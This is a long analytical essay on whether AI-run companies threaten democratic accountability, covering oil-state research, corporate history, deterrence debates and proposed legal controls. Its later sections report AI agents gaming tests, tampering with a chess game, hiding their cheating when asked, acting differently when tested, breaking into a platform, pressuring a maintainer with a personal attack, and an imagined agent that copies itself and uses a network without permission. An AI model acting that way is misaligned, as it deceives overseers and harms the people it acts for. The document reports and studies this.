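Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross rated each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of the economy. He then estimated how oil affected the rating five years later, controlling for the country's earlier rating, income, OECD membership and Muslim share of the population.

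In the model, a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. The difference fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

Ross considered three explanations for why oil wealth might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so that people demand less from it. It can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise in other countries. A state funded by automated firms could affect its citizens in the same ways. But scholars dispute the link between taxes and democracy. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation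 in the Middle East had led people to demand a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. They suspected that oil-rich countries differed from others in ways that would have made them less democratic even without oil, so they collected data going back to 1800 and used fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each country with itself at different times. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or had suffered no political harm. Ross reports a similar result in a footnote to his own article, where oil no longer has a significant effect once the model uses fixed effects.

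*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect before the 1970s, but since about 1980, countries with little or no oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also object that the count of 45 out of 53 has no comparison group. Many oil countries became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

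They attribute the change to who received the money. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments in the developing world nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Oil therefore seems to hold back democracy mainly when the money reaches the government. This is a problem for anyone who wants to tax automated firms to protect citizens, because heavy taxes would give the government the same kind of income. If the firms kept their profits, the oil evidence would be much less relevant, and the firms' structural power would be the greater worry.

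The small monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula may distort the oil studies. According to *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, the way these states became independent creates a false link between oil and autocracy. If oil helped tiny autocracies survive when their neighbours would otherwise have absorbed them, there would be more oil-rich autocracies even if oil had no effect on how countries were governed.

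*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries where oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy and competition in elections increased. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, though Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely.

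These results suggest that a government becomes more accountable when it needs its people's money again. A government funded by automated firms might never need that money again, because AI does not run out the way an oil field does.

### Why Norway stayed democratic

Oil seems to have done little political harm in countries that were already democratic. Ross saw no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei) found that sudden resource wealth had no effect on democracies but made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but not where democracy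 was already strong.

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an attentive press. It now invests the revenue in a national fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident. A country whose courts, media and elections work well when automation arrives might likewise fund itself by taxing automated firms and remain democratic.

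Norway is only a partial test of this, however. About 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs a productive population. Norwegians also staff its army, courts and ministries. Even the most oil-dependent autocracy needs human police officers, who could refuse to obey. The oil studies therefore indicate only that money from sources other than citizens can help autocrats stay in power, and that it has not usually destroyed established democracies. No oil state has shown what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

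People who bring the state little revenue can still have other leverage. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while 109 of every 1,000 infants in Equatorial Guinea were still dying that year. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the fear of revolt would restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

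### Taxing the firms and voting to limit them

Arbel and colleagues respond to the disempowerment argument by noting that the profits from automation will go to someone whether or not the law recognises companies run by AI. Without a new legal form, those profits may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. If AIs did business through A-corps, a government could tax the A-corps' assets and use the money to support people who had lost their jobs or to give everyone a basic income. Such a tax might also do less economic damage than a tax on wages, because heavily taxed people may choose to work less, while an AI may have no preference for leisure.

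They also point out that humans would keep the vote. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of good behaviour. They could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that AI managers did not all pursue the same goals.

This is a good defence of the A-corp, since banning one legal form would not stop automation. It is less convincing as an answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that voters could still use these powers when they needed them. They argue that redistribution changes who depends on whom. A government that taxes its citizens' wages needs their cooperation, but one that pays them an income can threaten to stop the payments, so protesting would be riskier for people who lived entirely on them. Pensioners have defended their payments well, but they had the support of a working population.

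Firms would also try to influence the rules. A licensing scheme that limited their size would pass through committees and technical drafting, where business usually does better than in a public vote. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more profit a limit costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, so they expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps. They see no concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they believe people can still intervene.

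AI companies are harder to tax if they can move abroad. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes them to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least power, and conclude that governments would have to act together. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's A-corps if these met minimum standards. They expect that if a few large economies adopted this system first, others would have strong reasons to follow. The system would address firms registering in lax countries, but it would not stop governments from competing to offer the lowest taxes.

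A firm can quickly register in another country, but its data centres and customers stay where they are. A government can tax what a firm sells to residents wherever the firm is registered, as long as the residents have money to spend. Governments have also cooperated on company tax, with more than 130 countries agreeing in 2021 to a minimum rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States from the main cross-border rules. A country that is home to the largest automated firms could demand a similar exemption.

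Voters can therefore pass taxes and limits most easily while the government still needs their work and the firms are still small. They could also demand shares in automated firms, which a later government would find harder to take away than a monthly payment. But even ownership might not protect them for long. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

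## Whether automated firms differ from the corporations that already exist

Companies run by humans already do much of what people fear from automated firms. They lobby, spend money on elections and often get the rules they want on issues that few voters follow. Some writers conclude that the corporation is itself a non-human agent, and that putting software in charge would change little.

### Corporations as slow AIs

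In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. The law treats them as persons, they pursue goals, and they can replace any employee who gets in the way, including the chief executive. A company has to bring in revenue or go under, so it will try to change the world around it when that is more profitable than improving its product. Stross's main example is the car industry, which lobbied for laws that suited cars. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, although governments eventually made cars much safer.

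Chiang (2017), another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that corporations, like this AI, lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. The people in charge of corporations are capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it.

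Mark O'Connell applied the idea to Argentina's plan for AI-run companies in *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, June 2026). O'Connell shares Harari's alarm about the plan but thinks Harari overlooks how far corporations already act as non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the damage to human life. The Nation's *Welcoming Our Robot Overlords* reports the philosopher Gabriele Contessa's more literal claim that large corporations are robots. Contessa defines a robot as something that pursues goals without a controller's supervision, and thinks a large corporation is too complex for any manager to supervise.

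The similarity between AI-run firms and existing corporations does not show that AI-run firms would be harmless. Some people conclude from it that the fear of these firms is exaggerated, because society has lived with corporations for centuries. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), compares this reasoning to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because the stars are the real fusion power plants. If corporations have done great harm while humans ran them, that is some reason to expect harm from automated ones.

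Stross himself concludes that the fear is justified but late, because corporations have already spent decades bending governments to their needs. He thinks this helps explain votes against the political establishment, such as Brexit. Regulators already struggle to control companies that corrupt officials, and he expects them to do worse against true AIs, which change too fast for the law to keep up.

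Chiang thinks fear of AI draws attention away from today's companies. He was much more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a future superintelligence. He considered whether technology companies were spreading this fear as a deliberate distraction, but decided that the people issuing the warnings were probably sincere. His complaint applies most to proposals that deal only with AI. It applies less to a limit on all corporate election spending, like Montana's, which would restrain both Amazon and an automated firm.

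### What a human-run company did in India

Companies run by humans can buy political favours, and the English East India Company was doing so within a century of its founding. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1695 the House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, one of the king's chief ministers, over a payment of more than 5,000 guineas connected with a new charter. The case collapsed after a witness left the country.

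The East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes from some 20 million people. It kept collecting them during the famine of 1769–70, when at least a million people died and perhaps many more. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, according to William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019). It also gained influence in Britain. Men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in Parliament, many members owned Company shares, and from 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year.

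Parliament gained leverage over the East India Company when the Company ran out of money. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million, and the first law to control the Company required its directors to show ministers their letters from India. Ten years later, a bill to hand the Company's powers to commissioners passed the House of Commons. The Company campaigned against the bill, the king put pressure on the House of Lords to reject it, and the government that had proposed it fell. A milder law in 1784 put ministers in charge of the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether from 1833. The Crown took over its territory in 1858 after a great rebellion, 93 years after the Company had won the right to tax Bengal.

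This history is strong evidence that a company can be dangerous without software running it. It is less encouraging about whether a state could regain control of an automated firm. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years, and in 1773 it needed public money, but a profitable automated firm might need neither. When the Company lost power, the British government took over, and Indians still had no vote on who governed them.

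### Managers who can go to prison

Whether automation would make companies more dangerous depends on what restrains human-run firms today. One difference is that an executive who breaks the law can go to prison, while software cannot. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, served about 12 years for fraud and other crimes.

People in large companies rarely go to prison for corporate crimes. Brandon Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, examined 306 agreements in which US prosecutors let a company avoid conviction, usually in return for a fine and promises to reform. Prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of these cases. US courts convicted more than 800 people after the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, but only one senior Wall Street banker went to prison over the 2008 financial crisis.

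The threat of prosecution may deter executives even when few are prosecuted, because those who obey the law out of fear never appear in the statistics. But the low numbers suggest that the threat is weak where many people each knew a little about a crime and prosecutors cannot prove that anyone at the top knew enough.

Automation would make that problem worse even in firms with human owners. A court could still jail an owner who told an AI to commit fraud. But if the owner asked only for higher profits and the AI deceived customers to raise them, prosecutors might find no human who had intended the crime. A critic quoted in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* called this "programmed impunity", in which humans keep the gains and shift responsibility onto machines.

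### Employees who refuse orders or tell the public

Employees can sometimes stop a company from doing something they object to. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Some resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. But employees often go along with wrongdoing. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests than on the road. The company sold about 11 million of these cars before US regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, after outside researchers had measured the cars' road emissions and noticed the discrepancy.

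*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than either the auditors or the main financial regulator did. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. Whistleblowing is a real check on corporate fraud, but the same economists later estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected at all.

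An AI-run firm would have fewer human witnesses, so it would lose much of this check unless its AI agents were willing to refuse or report. In experiments by the researcher Sumer Vaid, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time instead of copying a teammate's cheat. But in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the swarm. One possible reason is that agents mostly found the swarm's message board when they were already looking for ways to cheat.

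An owner can also replace an AI much more easily than a workforce. If one model refuses to falsify safety records, the owner can try a competitor's the same day. If Volkswagen's engineers had refused to rig emissions tests, the company would have had to find new ones, any of whom might have gone to the press. An AI's refusal is therefore a dependable check only if the other models available to the owner would also refuse.

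### Owners who want more than profit

Human owners have children, neighbours and consciences, and may not want their company to poison a river even if doing so is profitable. This restraint is strongest where one person or family owns a business and lives near it. In a large listed company, each shareholder has little say and may not know what the managers are doing. Shareholders do sometimes rebel, as they did in 2021 at the oil company ExxonMobil. The investment fund Engine No. 1 owned only about 0.02 percent of the company, but it persuaded other investors to elect three of its candidates to the board by arguing that ExxonMobil was unprepared for a shift away from oil. Its campaign appealed to investors' financial interests as well as their concern for the climate.

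The East India Company's owners restrained it only slightly. Its directors in London often opposed wars of conquest because of the expense, but letters to India took months to arrive, and commanders there regularly acted without waiting for approval and explained their decisions afterward.

Most automated firms will probably have human owners, so an owner's check on the firm would disappear only in an ownerless algorithmic entity. In other firms, it might become stronger. Contessa calls large corporations robots because nobody can supervise all their employees, but the owner of an AI-run chain could change the instructions to every branch at once. That would be good if the owner wanted safer products, but if the owner wanted something that employees used to resist, it would be harmful and make Chiang's worry about the people at the top of today's companies more pressing.

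### Speed, copying and shared models

A human-run firm needs meetings, signatures and new staff before it can act on a large scale, which gives regulators time to react. This delay is an unintended safeguard, and it often fails. Stross points out that Europe's highest court took until December 2017 to rule that Uber was a taxi service, about eight years after the company was founded and long after it had spread worldwide. Automated decisions can go wrong much faster. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, a US firm run by humans, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. An AI-run firm could act at a similar speed in hiring, contracts and lawsuits, where human-run firms are still slow.

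According to Boing Boing's account of LoPucki's article, algorithmic entities would also have the advantage of not losing knowledge when staff leave. If a state dissolves a company, a copy of its AI manager can run another one the next day with the same notes. Human managers sometimes close a company to escape its debts and open a similar one, and Britain can ban them from running companies for up to 15 years. That ban relies on there being only one of each person. It would be harder to enforce against an AI with thousands of copies, because an official may not be able to tell which companies use them.

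Many automated firms may also run on the same model, in which case they would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 companies each have the same opportunity to cheat customers, and each human manager independently has a 1 percent chance of taking it. About 100 companies would cheat. If the same AI model managed all 10,000 with the same instructions, the number might be close to zero or close to 10,000. Human-run firms already have a milder version of this problem. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it helped competing landlords align their prices. But the developer of a shared model can correct a fault in every firm at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 human managers.

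The choice of model could therefore matter a great deal. O'Connell describes five simulated societies that the company Emergence AI populated with ten AI agents each. The one run by Claude stayed stable, while the one run by Grok collapsed after a crime wave. ChatGPT's society had no crime, but all its agents died within ten days. Each model was tested only once, so chance may have strongly affected these results.

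### Whether penalties could deter an AI

In June 2026 Harari and President Milei argued about whether any penalty could replace prison. Harari wrote on 8 June that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy as the head of a company but, as a living being, fears ten years in prison even more. An AI chief executive would care only about the company, according to the extracts in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026). It would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its equivalent of death. In Ratopati's translation, Harari supports the claim that AIs cheat under pressure by citing an experiment in which models tampered with a chess game when they were losing to a stronger program.

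Milei replied on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He argued that it is contradictory to claim both that an AI cannot be punished and that it would do anything to escape bankruptcy. If an AI faces "death rather than prison", he argued, it has more to lose than a human executive and should take fewer risks. He said the law could dissolve its company, seize its assets or hold it liable. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing human-run companies after Enron.

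Harari's two claims are compatible, because the fear of bankruptcy affects healthy and failing companies differently. Suppose a healthy company has a 98 percent chance of surviving the year. Lying to its bank might raise that to 99 percent if the lie went undetected, but there is a one in four chance that the bank would find out and the state would dissolve the company. Lying would cut its overall chance of survival to about 74 percent, so an AI that cared only about survival would stay honest. Now suppose a failing company has a 10 percent chance of survival. If an undetected lie would raise that to 80 percent, with the same risk of discovery, lying would give it a 60 percent chance overall, and the AI would lie. Milei's argument therefore applies to healthy companies and Harari's to failing ones. A human manager of a failing company would also be tempted to lie, but would have to consider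 prison.

A company also cannot lose more than it has. If it owns $300,000 and has a one in three chance of being caught committing fraud, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, even if the fraud does $10 million of damage. The company can expect to gain from any fraud that pays more than that, provided its owners withdraw the money before it can be seized. Human-run companies have the same problem, but prison is one of the few penalties that still threatens a manager whose company has nothing left to seize.

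Milei also argued that legal personhood protects victims by giving them a company with assets to claim against, which he prefers to "no protection at all". But without a separate company, victims may be able to sue the people behind the business. PYMNTS reports that a federal court in California found a DAO could be treated as a general partnership, whose members do not have limited liability. Legal personhood helps victims only if the company has more money than the people it shields, or is easier to find.

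The threat of dissolution should deter an AI that wants its own company to survive, but it would do little to deter one with a wider goal if copies of that AI could carry on the same work in other companies.

Harari warned that Argentina could end up like Batavia, the colonial capital that the Dutch East India Company built after burning Jayakarta in 1619. Milei replied that the Dutch state had caused the abuse by delegating sovereign powers to the company, and that no ordinary company would ever hold the state's monopoly of power. The English East India Company's history partly supports Milei, since royal charters allowed it to raise troops and make war. But a company can also gain power that its home government never planned to give it. The English company got its right to tax Bengal from an emperor its army had recently defeated, and Parliament only later decided how to control what the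 company had won.

### How AI agents behave when they can break rules

Neither Harari nor Milei had much evidence about how AI managers respond to penalties. The closest test so far is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests and to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

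| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task, working alone | 7 percent |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96 percent |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68 percent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 percent |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82 percent |
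| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20 percent |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The line about the audit is the most relevant to Milei's argument. It mentioned a penalty for somebody else and reduced cheating by 28 percentage points, but about two-thirds of the agents still cheated. It did not specify the penalty or threaten the agent reading it, so a heavier or more direct threat might have worked better.

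Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the same networks were given a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

A company could create the same conditions by accident. If its accounting system approves an improper expense claim and keeps it where other agents can read it, they may treat the approval as permission. Human organisations have this problem too, and Vaid cites research showing that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so. But Vaid tested only programming tasks, deliberately planted the first cheat in most experiments, and used a single OpenAI model for about four-fifths of the agents.

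Gray Swan, an AI security startup, compares a wider range of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An owner's choice of model could therefore matter more than whether the manager is an AI.

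Gray Swan says in a report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet such temptations many times a day. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, an agent that met 100 a day would cheat nearly 300 times a year. The figure for ordinary work is probably lower, because Gray Swan built its scenarios to make cheating possible.

Results also vary widely between tests. Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but it has an 11 percent chance of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The next-best model has a 39 percent chance and Grok a 78 percent chance, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks attempted it, and most did not admit it when asked afterwards,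 according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This failure to admit cheating may matter more than the cheating itself, because an owner or a court would often have to rely on an AI manager's account of what it had done.

### From cheating on tests to breaking the law

An agent that cheats on a test has broken a short rule in its own instructions. This is worrying evidence about whether it would obey the law, since most laws are longer, vaguer and easier to overlook. But it does not show that the agent would defraud a customer, because the agent may see a faulty programming test as a puzzle that affects nobody. An agent that never cheats on such tests might still break a law it had not been told about. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents ordinary requests that could lead them to break European Union law. Giving them the text of the relevant regulation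 improved compliance but did not guarantee it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to prioritize finishing the task over complying with US copyright law.

Deterrence depends more directly on how agents respond to penalties. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models under the same regulations and found that compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models. Some models treated a rule as binding however it was worded, some obeyed only if it was phrased as a command, and some obeyed only when obeying was worth more to them than breaking it. Milei's penalties could work well on that last group if they were large and likely enough. But pressure from managers and colleagues caused many models to break rules they had otherwise followed, so an owner could get a model to break the law without openly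 ordering it to. Pressure could also make non-compliant agents start obeying.

In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, agents paid fines when they traded without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 and paid $51,750 in fines. The two strong models' record fits Milei's prediction that AI firms will be careful, but these models might have behaved just as well without the fines. Fines of about $2,280 per violation were clearly not enough to stop MiniMax from trading without approval.

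An agent's incentives in a test also differ from those in a real business. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, which makes them more like Harari's failing company than a profitable one with lawful ways to earn money. But O'Connell cites reporting that Claude is especially good at recognising tests and changes its behaviour when it does, so good test results may overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. Agents have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into accepting it. An AI-run company might do the same to an official who refused it a permit, though human-run companies have attacked their critics too.

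Vaid's experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show whether AI managers would be more or less law-abiding than the people they replace. Volkswagen's engineers also faced a test that their cars could not pass honestly while meeting the company's other goals, and they cheated for years. A much better comparison would give human managers and AI agents the same tasks, with the same chances of discovery and the same penalties for their company. Adding a personal penalty for the humans in half the trials would show how much difference the threat of prison makes.

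## Rules proposed to keep automated firms answerable to people

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several controls on automated firms that do not depend on how an AI manager reacts to penalties. The proposals would block different steps towards political domination.

| Proposal | What it could block | Who would enforce it | Easiest way round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denying AI legal personhood | AI owning property in its own name | Courts and registration offices | Put the AI in charge of an ordinary company |
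| Requiring a human controller | Software control of companies | Company registries and prosecutors | Pay someone to approve whatever the AI decides |
| The A-corp | Growth that officials cannot see or tax | A public registry and the businesses that deal with AI agents | Have a human place the orders |
| Size limits and licences | Growth beyond human-run rivals | A licensing agency | Split the firm into many companies |
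| AI agents that obey the law | Illegal ways of turning money into influence | Developers and government buyers | Use a model without the restriction |

Limits on company election spending, like Montana's and Hawaii's, restrict companies' political rights instead. None of the proposals in the table would protect voters if the state stopped needing their work, which is one reason some writers also want to share out the profits of automation.

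### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

In 2022 Idaho became the first US state to ban legal personhood for AI. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The governor signed the law on 31 March and it took effect on 1 July, according to Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

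Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, legislators and rule-making agencies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognizing it in AI. The ban also covers ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The law defines personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, so a Utah court could not give an AI even the limited status of a company. The governor signed the law on 21 March 2024 and it took effect on 1 May, according to *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), in which the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, asks a court to strike it down.

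Tennessee's governor signed a similar measure in April 2026, AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports. It excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills on AI personhood or consciousness since 2022, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts North Dakota among four states that have passed them. But Liebman points out that North Dakota's 2023 law only defines "person" and does not ban anything. The law's first draft would have denied personhood to corporations as well as AI.

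Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill to ban AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The sponsor, Cody Maynard, wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

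Laws that deny AI legal personhood probably do not reach a company that is itself a legal person but is run by an AI. Shawn Bayern designed the memberless LLC because software has no legal standing of its own, so a law confirming this does not block the method. Utah's list of entities that cannot be legal persons does not mention companies. If a Utah court let an AI-run LLC sue a supplier, it would be recognising the LLC as a person and could still treat the AI as the LLC's property. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also concludes that the bans do not address whether non-persons can run corporations.

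Idaho's law is more open to dispute. It preserves the status of any corporation or other business entity that the state recognised before 1 July 2022. An ordinary LLC with an AI manager should keep its status, because Idaho recognised LLCs long before then, but a new legal form for AI-run companies, such as the A-corp, would not be protected. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who sees a wider conflict between the ban and the personhood of companies that operate through AI, and wants Idaho to repeal the ban.

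A bill in Ohio goes further and would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. It would apply to Luna, the AI that runs Andon Market, if the shop were in Ohio. But an owner could give the title of executive to a human who followed the AI's advice on everything.

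### The Future of Life Institute's case against AI personhood

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, Brakel (2026) argues in *Should AIs be people too?* that a firm could give an AI its own legal status, have it take risks that the firm would never take in its own name, and let it fail when things went wrong. He also doubts that penalties would work, because nobody knows whether taking an AI's money or threatening to switch it off would affect it the way a fine or a prison sentence affects a person. Until somebody does, he wants responsibility to stay with the companies that make AI.

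Brakel also argues that one AI could become millions of near-identical copies overnight, all with the same interests, whereas the principle of one person, one vote assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. AIs with a right to free speech could also flood public debate at almost no cost and sue to overturn even modest rules, such as a requirement to label AI-written content.

Most Americans seem to agree with Brakel's conclusion. In a June 2026 poll he cites, 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 percent said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

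Brakel is right that a liability shield is dangerous, but a firm can already get one by forming an LLC and letting an AI run it. Companies in the United States also have free speech rights, although Brakel writes that corporate status stops well short of them, and an AI in control of a company could use those rights without being a legal person itself. People cannot trace every corporate decision to a human director, as the difficulty of prosecuting executives shows. Brakel's arguments support rules about who controls a company at least as strongly as they support a ban on AI personhood.

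### Whether one administrator can supervise a company

Argentina's bill is one of several proposals that would make a human answer for each automated company. US law already requires corporations, but not other firms, to have human managers. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) calls this a good compromise and would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations.

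One person might be unable to supervise an automated company. Suppose an AI-run retailer makes 5,000 decisions a day about prices, orders, refunds and staff. An administrator working eight hours would have less than six seconds for each. If only the 50 most important decisions needed approval, the administrator would have nearly ten minutes for each, but the AI would probably be choosing which 50 to submit.

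The administrator could instead check 50 randomly chosen decisions each day. If ten of the day's 5,000 decisions broke the law, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10 percent. Over 22 working days at the same rate, it would rise to about 89 percent. Random checks can uncover repeated overcharging of customers, but they would probably miss a single illegal payment to an official.

An administrator who cannot supervise may still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber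 for doing too little to counter the inattention caused by watching a machine that rarely needs correcting.

Owners who expect to pay for every harm their AI agents cause may run fewer of them or keep the riskiest decisions for themselves, even if they could not have foreseen any particular mistake. Arbel and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that punishing people for harm they could not practicably have prevented is unfair and deters nothing. They reason that the point of using an AI agent is to hand over decisions. But the threat of paying limits automation only if the person who pays also decides how much to automate, and a hired administrator with no shares and few savings does not make that decision.

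A rule requiring a human controller would be harder to evade if administrators had the legal power to stop the AI and could not each serve thousands of companies, as some nominee directors have. India limits most people to 20 directorships at a time. Officials could also ask which decisions an administrator had refused, since someone who had approved all of the last 10,000 requests would have trouble showing that they had read them.

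### How the A-corp would work

The A-corp would leave daily control with AIs but let officials find the humans who own them. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an imagined internet repair in 2030. A household's AI agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other developers. Together they speed up the connection, partly by using a defence contractor's network without permission. When FBI agents arrive three months later, some of the AIs no longer exist and none of the others admits responsibility.

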